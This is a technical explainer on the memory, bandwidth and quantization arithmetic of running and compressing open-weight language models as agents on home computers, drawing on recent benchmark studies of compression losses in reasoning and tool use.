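# Running and Fine-Tuning AI Agents on Consumer Hardware, and Whether Hardware Controls Can Reach It

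## What does a computer need to run an AI agent?

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text. Most people use them over the internet, and the models run in data centres controlled by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some developers also publish their models as files that anyone can download and run at home. This matters for policy proposals that would permit AI tools, which respond when a person asks for something, but restrict autonomous agents, which pursue a task by themselves over many steps. A company can enforce that distinction on the models it hosts, but people can run a downloaded model on any computer with enough memory to hold it. A rule about agents therefore has to account for all of those computers. Whether a computer can run a model depends mostly on how much memory it has and how fast its processor can read that memory.

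### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model consists almost entirely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A 27B model has 27 billion of them. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats with the longer text. A model is open-weight if its developer has put the parameters online for anyone to download and run.

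Models differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, large parts of the network are split into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts to use for each token. The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to store them all.

An agent is a model running in a loop. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for coding agents. The user makes a request, and the model either answers or calls a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. After a tool call, the software appends the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The paper's data come from about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and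 OpenAI. The average request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes. A few very long runs raise these averages. The median request led to two tool calls, but one in a hundred led to 113 or more.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands in that text, keeps the history and starts the next round. Harnesses are ordinary programs, and people freely swap models in and out of them. Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops the Qwen family of open-weight models, advertises that Qwen3.6-27B works in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Qwen Code. Qwen's download page for an older model, Qwen3-32B, includes the few commands needed to start the model on the user's own machine and connect it to two agent programs, Pi and Hermes Agent. The same model file can therefore run as a chatbot or an agent, depending on the software around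 it. The difference for the hardware is that agent sessions run much longer than chats, and longer sessions need more memory.

### The memory sum

The memory requirement is the sum of the weights, a store of the text already processed (the KV cache), and some overhead. The two large items follow simple formulas:

*weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

*KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens*

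Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters, so its weights should take 65.6 GB, and the files Qwen distributes total 65.5 GB. Few personal computers have that much free memory. People who run models at home mostly use quantized copies, which store each parameter in fewer bits but lose some quality. A "4-bit" format takes roughly 4.5 bits per parameter when its scaling data is included, which brings the same model down to 18.5 GB. Actual downloads often take slightly more space per parameter. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* lists Google's Gemma 3 27B at 17 GB in the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, which is about 5 bits per parameter.

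A model of this type passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer contains an attention step that compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The comparison uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how relevant the earlier token is, and the value is what it contributes. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Otherwise, the machine would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The formula comes from *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. It starts with a 2 because each token needs both a key and a value.

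Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads (a head is one of several parallel copies of the attention step). This example takes its head size from the model's predecessor, Qwen2.5-32B, whose configuration file on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, implies a size of 5,120 ÷ 40 = 128. With 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes to the cache, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A short chat of 2,000 tokens then needs 0.5 GB, which is little next to the weights. An agent session of 100,000 tokens needs 26.2 GB, which is more than the compressed weights; the cache outgrows them at about 70,000 tokens. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold the model with the chat, which takes 19.0 GB in total, but not with the agent session, which takes 44.7 GB.

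Overhead is harder to predict. The intermediate results of the calculation are small, about 80 MB in the textbook's example of an 8,000-token prompt, but software can allocate far more memory than it needs. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with roughly 7 billion parameters, on 8,192 tokens. The formulas give 15.7 GB for the weights and cache, but the allocation peaked at 23.24 GB. Chen used general research software, and programs for home use probably use less memory. Still, a model will not run on a card if its weights and cache alone would fill the card's memory.

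Agent sessions can reach 100,000 tokens in practice. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median model call carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter but fast-growing sessions in Microsoft's own services. In one research agent, the median context rose from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. Both datasets come from hosted models with large context windows, where nobody was trying to save memory. On a small machine, a harness can save memory by summarising the older history and discarding the original, as coding agents already do when they near a model's limit. The summary loses detail, so the agent may have to open the same files again.

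### Newer attention designs need a smaller cache

Qwen3-32B needs only a quarter of a megabyte of cache per token because several attention heads share one set of keys and values, with little loss of quality. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model without this sharing, has 40 key-value heads in each of its 40 layers. How To Scale Your Model puts its cache at 6.7 GB for 8,192 tokens. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would take 82 GB, though the model is less than half the size of Qwen3-32B. Designers can also limit some layers to a window of recent text, so that the cache in those layers stops growing, or let neighbouring layers share a cache. Whoever runs the model can store the cache at lower precision; using 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size.

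Recent Qwen models need even less memory per token. According to Qwen, the dense model Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, and only every fourth uses full attention. The other 48 use a form of linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for each token. The 16 full-attention layers each have 4 key-value heads of size 256, so each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, a quarter of what Qwen3-32B needs. A fixed-size summary cannot hold everything in a long text, which is presumably why the designers kept full attention in some layers.

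| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 65.6 GB | 54.0 GB |
| Weights at 4.5 bits | 18.5 GB | 15.2 GB |
| KV cache, 2,000-token chat | 0.5 GB | 0.1 GB |
| KV cache, 100,000-token agent session | 26.2 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Sum at 4.5 bits, chat | 19.0 GB | 15.3 GB |
| Sum at 4.5 bits, agent session | 44.7 GB | 21.7 GB |
| Sum at 16 bits, agent session | 91.8 GB | 60.6 GB |

These calculations leave out overhead. Moving from chat to agent use more than doubles the memory requirement with the older design but adds about 40 per cent with the newer one, where the whole session just fits on a 24 GB card. In Qwen3.8-27B, the cache becomes larger than the compressed weights only at about 232,000 tokens, close to the model's native limit of 262,144.

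Older estimates of agent memory can overstate what newer models need. Arya and colleagues estimate that in the largest one per cent of research sessions, the cache alone needs more than 80 GB, the memory of an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip. Microsoft keeps its models confidential, so they based the estimate on the published layout of Llama-2-70B, which uses 327,680 bytes of cache per token. With the layout of Qwen3.8-27B, the same sessions would need a fifth as much memory for the cache.

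### How fast the model writes

To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory, along with the KV cache. It does very little with each number once it has it: *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the work at one or two arithmetic operations per byte. Processors can do far more than that in the time a byte takes to arrive. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) works out a ratio of about 79 operations per byte for the RTX 3070 Laptop, a graphics chip for gaming laptops. Most of its arithmetic capacity therefore sits idle while the model writes, and memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second that the processor can read, sets the pace:

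*maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights used + bytes of KV cache)*

The table gives ceilings in tokens per second for two example machines, with weights at 4.5 bits. Nvidia's L40S is a professional graphics card with a memory bandwidth of 864 GB/s, in the range of the better gaming cards. Apple's M4 Max, a chip sold in laptops and desktops, has unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. It reads this memory at 546 GB/s, the lowest bandwidth among the machines that *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared.

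| | 2,000-token chat | 100,000-token session |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, L40S card | 46 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B, M4 Max | 29 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, L40S card | 56 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, M4 Max | 36 | 25 |

Every entry exceeds the five to ten tokens per second that Engadget gives as most people's reading pace. But an agent's speed matters for how soon it finishes the task, not for keeping up with a reader, since nobody reads most of what it writes. The sessions of Zhu and colleagues averaged roughly 520 output tokens per model call, or about 4,600 per request, which would take about three minutes to write at 25 tokens per second. The hosted models in the same data wrote at a median of 47 tokens per second (Claude) and 34 (Codex). So a good laptop's maximum speed is roughly comparable to a commercial service's, at least for a model of this size.

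Real machines fall short of these ceilings. Chen measured the gap by running three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for a single user on four Nvidia cards. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a short text, the L4, whose memory runs at only 300 GB/s, reached 81 per cent of its theoretical speed, and the L40S reached 72 per cent. The H100, at 3,350 GB/s, reached only 27 per cent. Much of the loss on the H100 came from the main processor, which has to launch thousands of small operations on the card for every token and cannot keep up with very fast memory. Bundling those launches together sped up the H100 by 26 per cent and the L4 by 3 per cent. With longer texts of 16,384 tokens, the L40S fell to between 34 and 49 per cent of its theoretical speed, depending on the model. An agent session of 100,000 tokens may well fall further short, so the right-hand column above deserves more scepticism than the left.

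Smaller weights should make a model write proportionally faster, but that too depends on software. On the L4, Chen's model took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. One 4-bit format only cut this to 59 milliseconds, while another, with code tuned for that generation of card, cut it to 17. The H100, with eleven times the L4's bandwidth, took 12 milliseconds on the 16-bit model. Comparing that with the L4's 17 milliseconds overstates how well the cheaper card does, because the H100 could have used compressed weights too. Still, the results show that a data-centre chip's bandwidth advantage shrinks considerably when it serves one user.

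Data centres gain by serving many users at once. The processor fetches the weights once and uses them for one token of every user's text, so the whole group shares the time spent fetching. One person running several agents at once at home gains in the same way, but the gain is limited because each session needs its own KV cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out. Four agents on Qwen3.8-27B, each with 100,000 tokens of context, would need 41.4 GB and could together write at most 83 tokens per second on the L40S, compared with 40 for one agent alone. Each of the four would run at about half the speed of a single agent.

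### How fast the model reads

Reading a prompt works differently. All its tokens are there from the start, so the model can process thousands of them together, and each parameter that arrives from memory serves the whole batch. Now the arithmetic is the bottleneck. Each token costs about two operations per parameter, so 100,000 tokens through a 27B model take 2 × 27 billion × 100,000 = 5.4 quadrillion operations, before counting the attention step. The RTX 3070 Laptop can do 20.3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. It has too little memory for such a model, but a chip of that speed with enough memory would need about four and a half minutes before it wrote its first word. (Lower-precision arithmetic goes faster on most graphics chips; no chip sustains its peak.)

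This hardly matters for chat, because people type short messages. But most of the tokens an agent processes are input, because it opens files, runs commands and reads the output, and the harness sends the entire history back to the model at every call. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, its session holds 100,000 tokens by the end, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens of input. Processing all of that from scratch would take almost two hours on the chip above.

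Keeping the KV cache between calls avoids most of this. The history has not changed, so its keys and values are still valid, and the model only has to process the new tokens. For the median of 875 new tokens that Zhu and colleagues report, that takes a little over two seconds on the same chip. This technique, called prefix caching, works just as well outside the big providers. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when a company ran an open-weight model, GLM, on its own server as a coding agent, 86.4 per cent of the prompt tokens came from the cache.

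Input that misses the cache can still take a lot of processing. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7 per cent of input tokens came from the cache, yet reprocessing earlier input that was no longer cached took 3.8 times as much work as processing new input. Most misses came after the provider cleared the cache while the user was reading or typing. There is less reason to clear it on a machine with one owner. Even when the graphics memory is full, the software can move an idle session's cache to ordinary system memory, which *How To Scale Your Model* describes as usually too slow for generation but fast enough for holding an idle cache.

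A badly made harness can lose the saving. Each key and value depends on all the text before it, so a change near the beginning, even a new timestamp, invalidates every key and value after it. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports reuse rates of up to 99 per cent for some agents and 1 per cent or less for a "deep research" agent that rearranges its context at every turn. Arya and colleagues measured 80 per cent for Microsoft's deep research product. The difference seems to come from how the harness assembles the text, and anyone who runs a local agent can choose the harness.

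### Speculative decoding

Models read tokens faster than they write them, so a model can check many tokens in nearly the time it takes to write one. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up writing. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, say three, and the large model checks them all in one pass, fetching its weights once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one that fails, then supplies the next token itself. With the standard acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token alone.

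The gain depends on how often the guesses are accepted. If each has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, three guesses yield an average of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 = 2.5 tokens per pass, though drafting takes up some of the time saved. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the method can up to double speed with no loss of performance. Qwen trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict several tokens at once, and software can use those extra predictions as the draft, so the user doesn't need a second model or the memory to hold it. The method especially suits personal machines because serving a single user leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle, but it does not shorten the time the model takes to process its input.

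### Mixture of experts, and models that do not fit

A model's speed depends on how many parameters it uses for each token, and its storage depends on how many it has in total. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while an MoE model may use only a tenth of them. AI Beat (2026) compares Qwen3.6-27B, which is dense, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model that has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the MoE model takes 19.7 GB to store, against 15.2 GB for the dense one, but the processor reads only 1.7 GB of it for each token. Ignoring the cache, the maximum speed on the M4 Max is 36 tokens per second for the dense model and over 300 for the MoE model. Other overheads would keep the MoE model well below that maximum, but it would still be faster.

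An MoE model needs as much memory as a dense model with the same number of parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token, but Engadget lists its download at 14 GB, nearly all the memory of a 16 GB computer. The larger gpt-oss-120B fits in 128 GB of unified memory at 4 bits, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Machines with a lot of moderately fast memory have become attractive for local AI partly because MoE models need the capacity but can do without the highest speed.

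If the weights exceed the graphics card's memory, the software can leave part of them in system memory, where the main processor works on them. This offloading slows the model out of proportion to the share of weights offloaded. Suppose system memory delivers 100 GB/s, about what *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* gives for the memory of a small Nvidia board, and holds a quarter of the dense 27B model's weights. For each token, the L40S reads its three quarters in 13 milliseconds, and the remaining quarter takes another 38. The total of 51 milliseconds lowers the ceiling from 57 tokens per second to 20.

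MoE models lose less speed when they run from system memory. A computer with no graphics card that kept all of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in system memory could in principle write 59 tokens per second, compared with fewer than 7 for the dense 27B model. Reading input would still be slow, because a main processor does arithmetic much more slowly than a graphics chip, and an agent without a well-kept cache could face long waits at every step.

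As a last resort, a model that doesn't fit in memory can be read from disk. A fast solid-state drive delivers perhaps 5 GB/s, so a dense 27B model read from the drive for every token would take three seconds per token, or eleven minutes for the 214 tokens of a typical agent step. The MoE model would generate about three tokens per second, which is enough for a job that can run overnight, and somewhat more if the experts it uses most stay in memory.

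The largest open-weight models are hard to run even with all of these methods combined. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, estimates that it needs around 600 GB of graphics and system memory combined at 4 bits, according to Engadget. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights alone take up roughly 1.4 TB.

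## How far can a model be compressed before it gets worse?

Compression largely determines which computers can hold a given model. A true 2-bit format would shrink the weights of a 27B model to 7 or 8 GB, about half their size at 4.5 bits. But removing bits reduces accuracy, because the stored weights match the originals less closely. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that models lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits, lose little on ordinary tests at 4 bits, and break down somewhere below that. They agree less about agents, which make many decisions in a row and can fail a task because of a single bad one.

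### Rounding a block of weights

Quantization software splits the weights into blocks, commonly of 32, 64 or 128 numbers, and gives each block its own scale. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, define the scale as the step between neighbouring values:

*step size = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2^bits − 1)*

For example, a block of eight weights might range from −0.46 to 0.44. Four bits allow 16 codes, which divide that range of 0.90 into 15 steps of 0.06. The software calculates how many steps each weight is above the smallest weight, rounds that to a whole number and stores it as the code. When the model runs, the software multiplies the code by 0.06 and subtracts 0.46 to get the approximate weight.

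| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Stored code | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Restored weight | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Error | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

The errors average 0.01, about 4 per cent of the average size of these weights. Using three bits would raise the average error to 0.027, and using two would raise it to 0.065, or 28 per cent of the average weight size. Two bits can represent only four values, so −0.30, −0.17 and −0.03 all become −0.16.

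One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of every other weight in its block. If the largest weight here were 2.54, the step would grow to 0.20 and the small weights would lose most of their detail. Smaller blocks limit this damage, but every block has to store its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which is why a typical 4-bit format takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

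### Better ways to round

Rounding each weight to the nearest step counts all errors equally, but an error matters only as much as it changes the layer's output. The better methods estimate that change by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model.

GPTQ, one of the two most common methods, rounds each layer's weights in order, adjusting those it has not yet rounded so that the layer's output on the calibration data changes as little as possible. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, GPTQ can make up for rounding one input's weight up by lowering the other's. The other method, AWQ, looks for input channels that carry large values, because errors in the weights that multiply them do more harm. It enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks the matching inputs by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but makes the rounding error smaller relative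 to the weight.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared these methods on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. At 16 bits it averaged 72.5 per cent on six tests of maths, science, code and general reasoning. Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered that to 61.2, while GPTQ kept 71.6 and AWQ 73.2. (AWQ's gain over the original is presumably noise, since five of the tests used 100 questions each and the sixth used 30.)

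The calibration text can matter more than the compression method. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Qwen3-4B scored 28 per cent after calibration on Wikipedia text and 65 per cent after calibration on maths solutions that the original model had written. Someone who downloads a ready-made compressed model may be unable to tell which text its maker used.

Most people who run models at home use files made for llama.cpp, an open-source program, and these files mix bit widths. A file labelled Q4_K_M stores most weights at about 4 bits and some of the more sensitive ones at 6. The labels are approximate, and a Q2_K file usually averages about 3 bits per weight. Labels in research papers can be even less accurate. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), a "2-bit" version of Qwen3-30B-A3B effectively took 7.23 bits per weight because each expert had its own table of values.

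Some newer formats use 4-bit floating-point numbers. Their 16 codes represent values that are close together near zero and further apart at the extremes, which suits weights because most of them are small. In MXFP4, one such format, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Recent Nvidia chips can calculate with 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. The chip has to convert ordinary 4-bit weights back to higher precision before multiplying, so they reduce memory traffic but not arithmetic.

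All of these methods compress a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during further training so that the weights can adapt to it, but somebody has to pay for the training run. Lian and colleagues scored 68 per cent with a 3-bit Qwen3-4B trained this way, against 73 at full precision and 65 for their best GPTQ version. *Right On Q* (2026) trains the quantized model on reasoning that the model itself generated. At 2 bits, this beat the best rival method by more than 10 points on both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the 4B model outscored every 2-bit version of the 8B model from the rival methods.

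Ternary models go further, limiting each weight to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. This takes about 1.6 bits per weight and turns most multiplication into adding, subtracting or skipping. Rounding an ordinary model's weights this coarsely would ruin the model, so developers normally train ternary models with ternary weights from the start. A home user therefore cannot make one by converting the file of a strong existing model. Microsoft released a ternary model with 2 billion parameters in 2025.

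### Losses at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found no meaningful loss of accuracy at 8 bits, even when they also rounded the intermediate values of the calculation. With 4-bit weights, the loss was around one point (1.4 for the 1.5B model, for example). At 3 bits, it usually exceeded three points. The loss was up to four times as large on hard competition problems as on primary-school arithmetic.

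Lian and colleagues found that the effect of compression depends heavily on the size of the model and the kind of test. Their general tests are three multiple-choice sets on knowledge and common sense. Their tool test is the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model must make a series of tool calls. GPTQ was the only compression method they used in the tool test.

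| | Reasoning tests | General tests | Length of reasoning | Tool test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 bits | 72.5% | 63.7% | – | 52.1% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6% | 60.7% | +12% | 50.9% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1% | 61.0% | +49% | 31.4% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7% | 60.3% | +276% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16 bits | 74.8% | 73.0% | – | 55.9% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 74.6% | 73.0% | +4% | 54.1% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 74.7% | 71.3% | +19% | 47.3% |
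| 3 bits, AWQ | 68.4% | 68.7% | +33% | – |

Multiple-choice tests would have missed most of this damage. With 3-bit AWQ, the 4B model lost only about three points on them but 27 on reasoning tests. Reasoning tests can also miss damage that matters for agents. With 3-bit GPTQ, the 30B model matched the uncompressed model on reasoning but lost nearly nine points on tool calls.

The longer reasoning can cancel the speed gained from compression. On one of the reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 at 16 bits, even though it generated each token 1.2 to 1.4 times faster at 4 bits. A home machine serving one user can gain more speed per token than that, but the extra tokens also fill its KV cache sooner.

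*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines why quantization lengthens a model's output. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, 3-bit AWQ lowered a 1.5B model's accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent. In 139 of its 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 failures at full precision. The two versions differed most in how often they produced words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and hardly at all on mathematical symbols. Lowering the probability of 50 such words shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 per cent across five models, usually without reducing accuracy. The same 3-bit method lowered a 14B model's accuracy by only 4 points on average.

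Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that quantized models do not write longer outputs, although they too saw longer outputs from small models at very low precision. The disagreement with the two later papers is at 4 bits, where Lian and colleagues still measured increases of 4 to 14 per cent on the two Qwen models with GPTQ and AWQ.

Researchers disagree on whether 8 bits is safe. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports that rounding both weights and intermediate values to 8 bits made a research agent retry 3.5 times as often, because it got more derivations and structured outputs wrong. Each step ran faster, but the whole task took longer. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results on reasoning tests at the same bit widths. Most model files for home use round only the weights, which degrades the model less.

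### Tool calls and long tasks

An agent can notice a failed tool call and try again, so a benchmark that scores only the final outcome may miss errors along the way. Jang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), using six open-weight models on τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer and uses tools to change records. They ran 456 episodes for each combination of model, subject area and precision. At 8 bits they found no significant damage. At 4 bits no final score changed significantly, but the agent made significantly more wrong tool calls in two of the ten combinations of model and subject area.

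The worst case was Google's Gemma-4-31B on telecom support. Between 16 and 4 bits, its score fell only from 66.7 to 65.4 per cent, but its calls to tools it did not have rose from 649 to 1,646, or from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent of all its calls. Nearly all of these were to tools that did exist, but on the customer's side, such as the switch for aeroplane mode. The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode, and the agent recovered about equally often at both precisions. When Jang and colleagues counted only episodes with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the two precisions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. They recalculated this from the existing runs, so a new test with a stricter limit might give a different result.

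Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. Under half a per cent of its telecom calls went to missing tools at either precision, and a stricter limit exposed no gap between the two. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise changes a decision only where two options already score almost equally, so it mostly makes a model's existing mistakes more frequent. Only 3 of Gemma's 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not record the scores behind each choice. A prompt that repeated the list of tools after each failure cut Gemma's wrong calls to 82 and raised its 4-bit score to 71.3 per cent.

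Some errors cannot be fixed by a second try, though, such as when an agent permanently deletes a file or sends a message it cannot take back. Suppose 0.1 per cent of its tool calls end in such an error. A request with two calls, the median in the coding sessions of Zhu and colleagues, then avoids these errors 99.8 per cent of the time, and one with 113 calls avoids them 89 per cent of the time. If quantization multiplies the error rate by 2.5, as it did for Gemma's wrong calls, those rates fall to 99.5 per cent for the short request and 75 per cent for the long one. It is unknown whether irreversible errors grow at that rate, but a test of short tasks would hardly detect such an increase.

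Comparisons of 8-bit and 4-bit agents also depend on the scoring. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested two older models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on twenty tasks in which tools failed temporarily. Under one prompt, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.5 points higher on recovery than the 8-bit version when Hu scored each on the tasks it could solve without faults. Scoring both on the same tasks removed the difference, and scoring the whole process put the 8-bit version 28.3 points ahead.

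Small coding tests have the same weakness. The blog Desigeek ran Qwen3.6-27B as a coding agent on 34 Python exercises. On the first attempt, it solved 9 at 16 bits, 15 at 8 bits and 14 with 4-bit AWQ. A later run with nominally the same 8-bit set-up solved only 10, so differences of five tasks are weak evidence that compression helps or hurts, though 4 bits did no obvious harm. Another 4-bit file of the same model loaded normally but produced only punctuation, a failure that any user would notice at once.

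### The collapse at two bits

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested how well three models used tools when compressed to various levels from 8 bits down to 2, running them on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The 67 tasks used Polish prompts and five simulated weather tools. The models were Bielik-11B, a 7B model derived from it, and an 8B model from another family.

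| Share of tasks passed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models' scores collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit files. The 11B model's score also dipped at 4 bits, but the dip was not statistically significant after correction and has no known cause. An earlier version of the test placed the collapse between 4 and 3 bits because a scoring fault rejected correctly computed answers that had been harmlessly rounded.

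A collapsed agent can still produce well-formed answers. In 37 of its 64 failures, the 2-bit Bielik-11B gave such an answer at the first step without calling any tool, and all but one of these answers included a temperature, a forecast or a claim of a sent alert that no tool had produced. A user who read only the answers could miss the failure. When the 7B model failed, it typically went through several steps before giving a wrong answer or running out of steps.

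### Compressing the KV cache

The same rounding works on the cache. Software compresses each new key and value as the model runs, often keeping the most recent ones at full precision. At 4 bits, the cache for a 100,000-token session on Qwen3-32B shrinks to about 6.6 GB. With 4-bit weights, the total is about 25 GB, still slightly too large for a 24 GB card. Compression saves less memory on Qwen3.8-27B, because its uncompressed cache is already about as small as Qwen3-32B's compressed one.

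Liu and colleagues found that, with the best method, compressing the cache to 4 bits lost almost no accuracy on reasoning tests. On the Desigeek exercises, the model solved 85 per cent of tasks within two attempts using an 8-bit cache with calibrated scales, 74 per cent using an uncalibrated 8-bit cache, and 76 per cent using an uncompressed one. Since a compressed cache outscored the uncompressed one, these differences too may be noise. Jang and colleagues kept the cache at 16 bits throughout, so their results don't show what happens when a user compresses both the weights and the cache, as someone short of memory would.

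Software can also save memory by eviction, which deletes the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) found that eviction worked better than rounding for models whose weights take less than about 4 GB, and that the two were competitive for larger models. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (Li, 2026) favours rounding more strongly. It found that keeping more tokens at lower precision beat eviction alone in 17 of 18 settings. When Qwen3-8B attempted competition maths on the tightest memory budget, 91 per cent of attempts ran to the length limit with eviction, compared with 40 per cent with a mixture of both methods. Eviction has an extra risk for agents, because a file name that looks unimportant now may matter fifty steps later.

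### Making the model itself smaller

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can learn from the large one's text or from the probabilities the large one assigns to each possible next token. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its R1-Distill models by training existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples from its much larger R1. Distillation requires a training run and the computing time to produce the samples, so it is usually done by developers rather than users. The result is an ordinary model that anyone can quantize. In tests by Liu and colleagues, distilled reasoning models tolerated quantization better than QwQ-32B, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

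Pruning removes parts of a model, and developers often follow it with distillation to repair the damage. The 7B model in Prejzner's study was made by cutting Bielik-11B from 11 to 7.35 billion parameters and then training the smaller model on the original's outputs. At 8 bits, it passed 45 per cent of the tool tasks, while Bielik-11B passed 81 per cent. In this study, cutting a third of the parameters lowered the pass rate far more than going from 8 bits to 3 did, although the two models also differ in their later training.

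Mixture-of-experts models are easier to compress, because some experts contribute little. REAP, a method from the chip company Cerebras, runs calibration text through the model and scores each expert by the size of its output and the weight the router gives it, averaged over the tokens that use it. It then deletes the lowest-scoring experts without retraining. The developers' paper, *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), reports a loss of at most 2 per cent on code generation after deleting half the experts of two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. This cuts memory use by nearly half, but the model generates text no faster, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token.

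Removing an expert that does little for code may harm the model's performance on something else. Lasby and colleagues themselves warn that multiple-choice tests can mislead, because the model never has to write anything. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) adds that earlier studies of Mixtral, an older model, tested only two levels of pruning on an easy exam. On a harder version of the exam, with five levels of pruning, scores fell steadily as more experts were removed. Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, deleted half the experts and tested five areas, including safety and ethics. Their method kept up to 10.6 per cent more of the original performance than earlier methods and varied less between tasks, which implies that the earlier methods harmed some abilities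 more than others.

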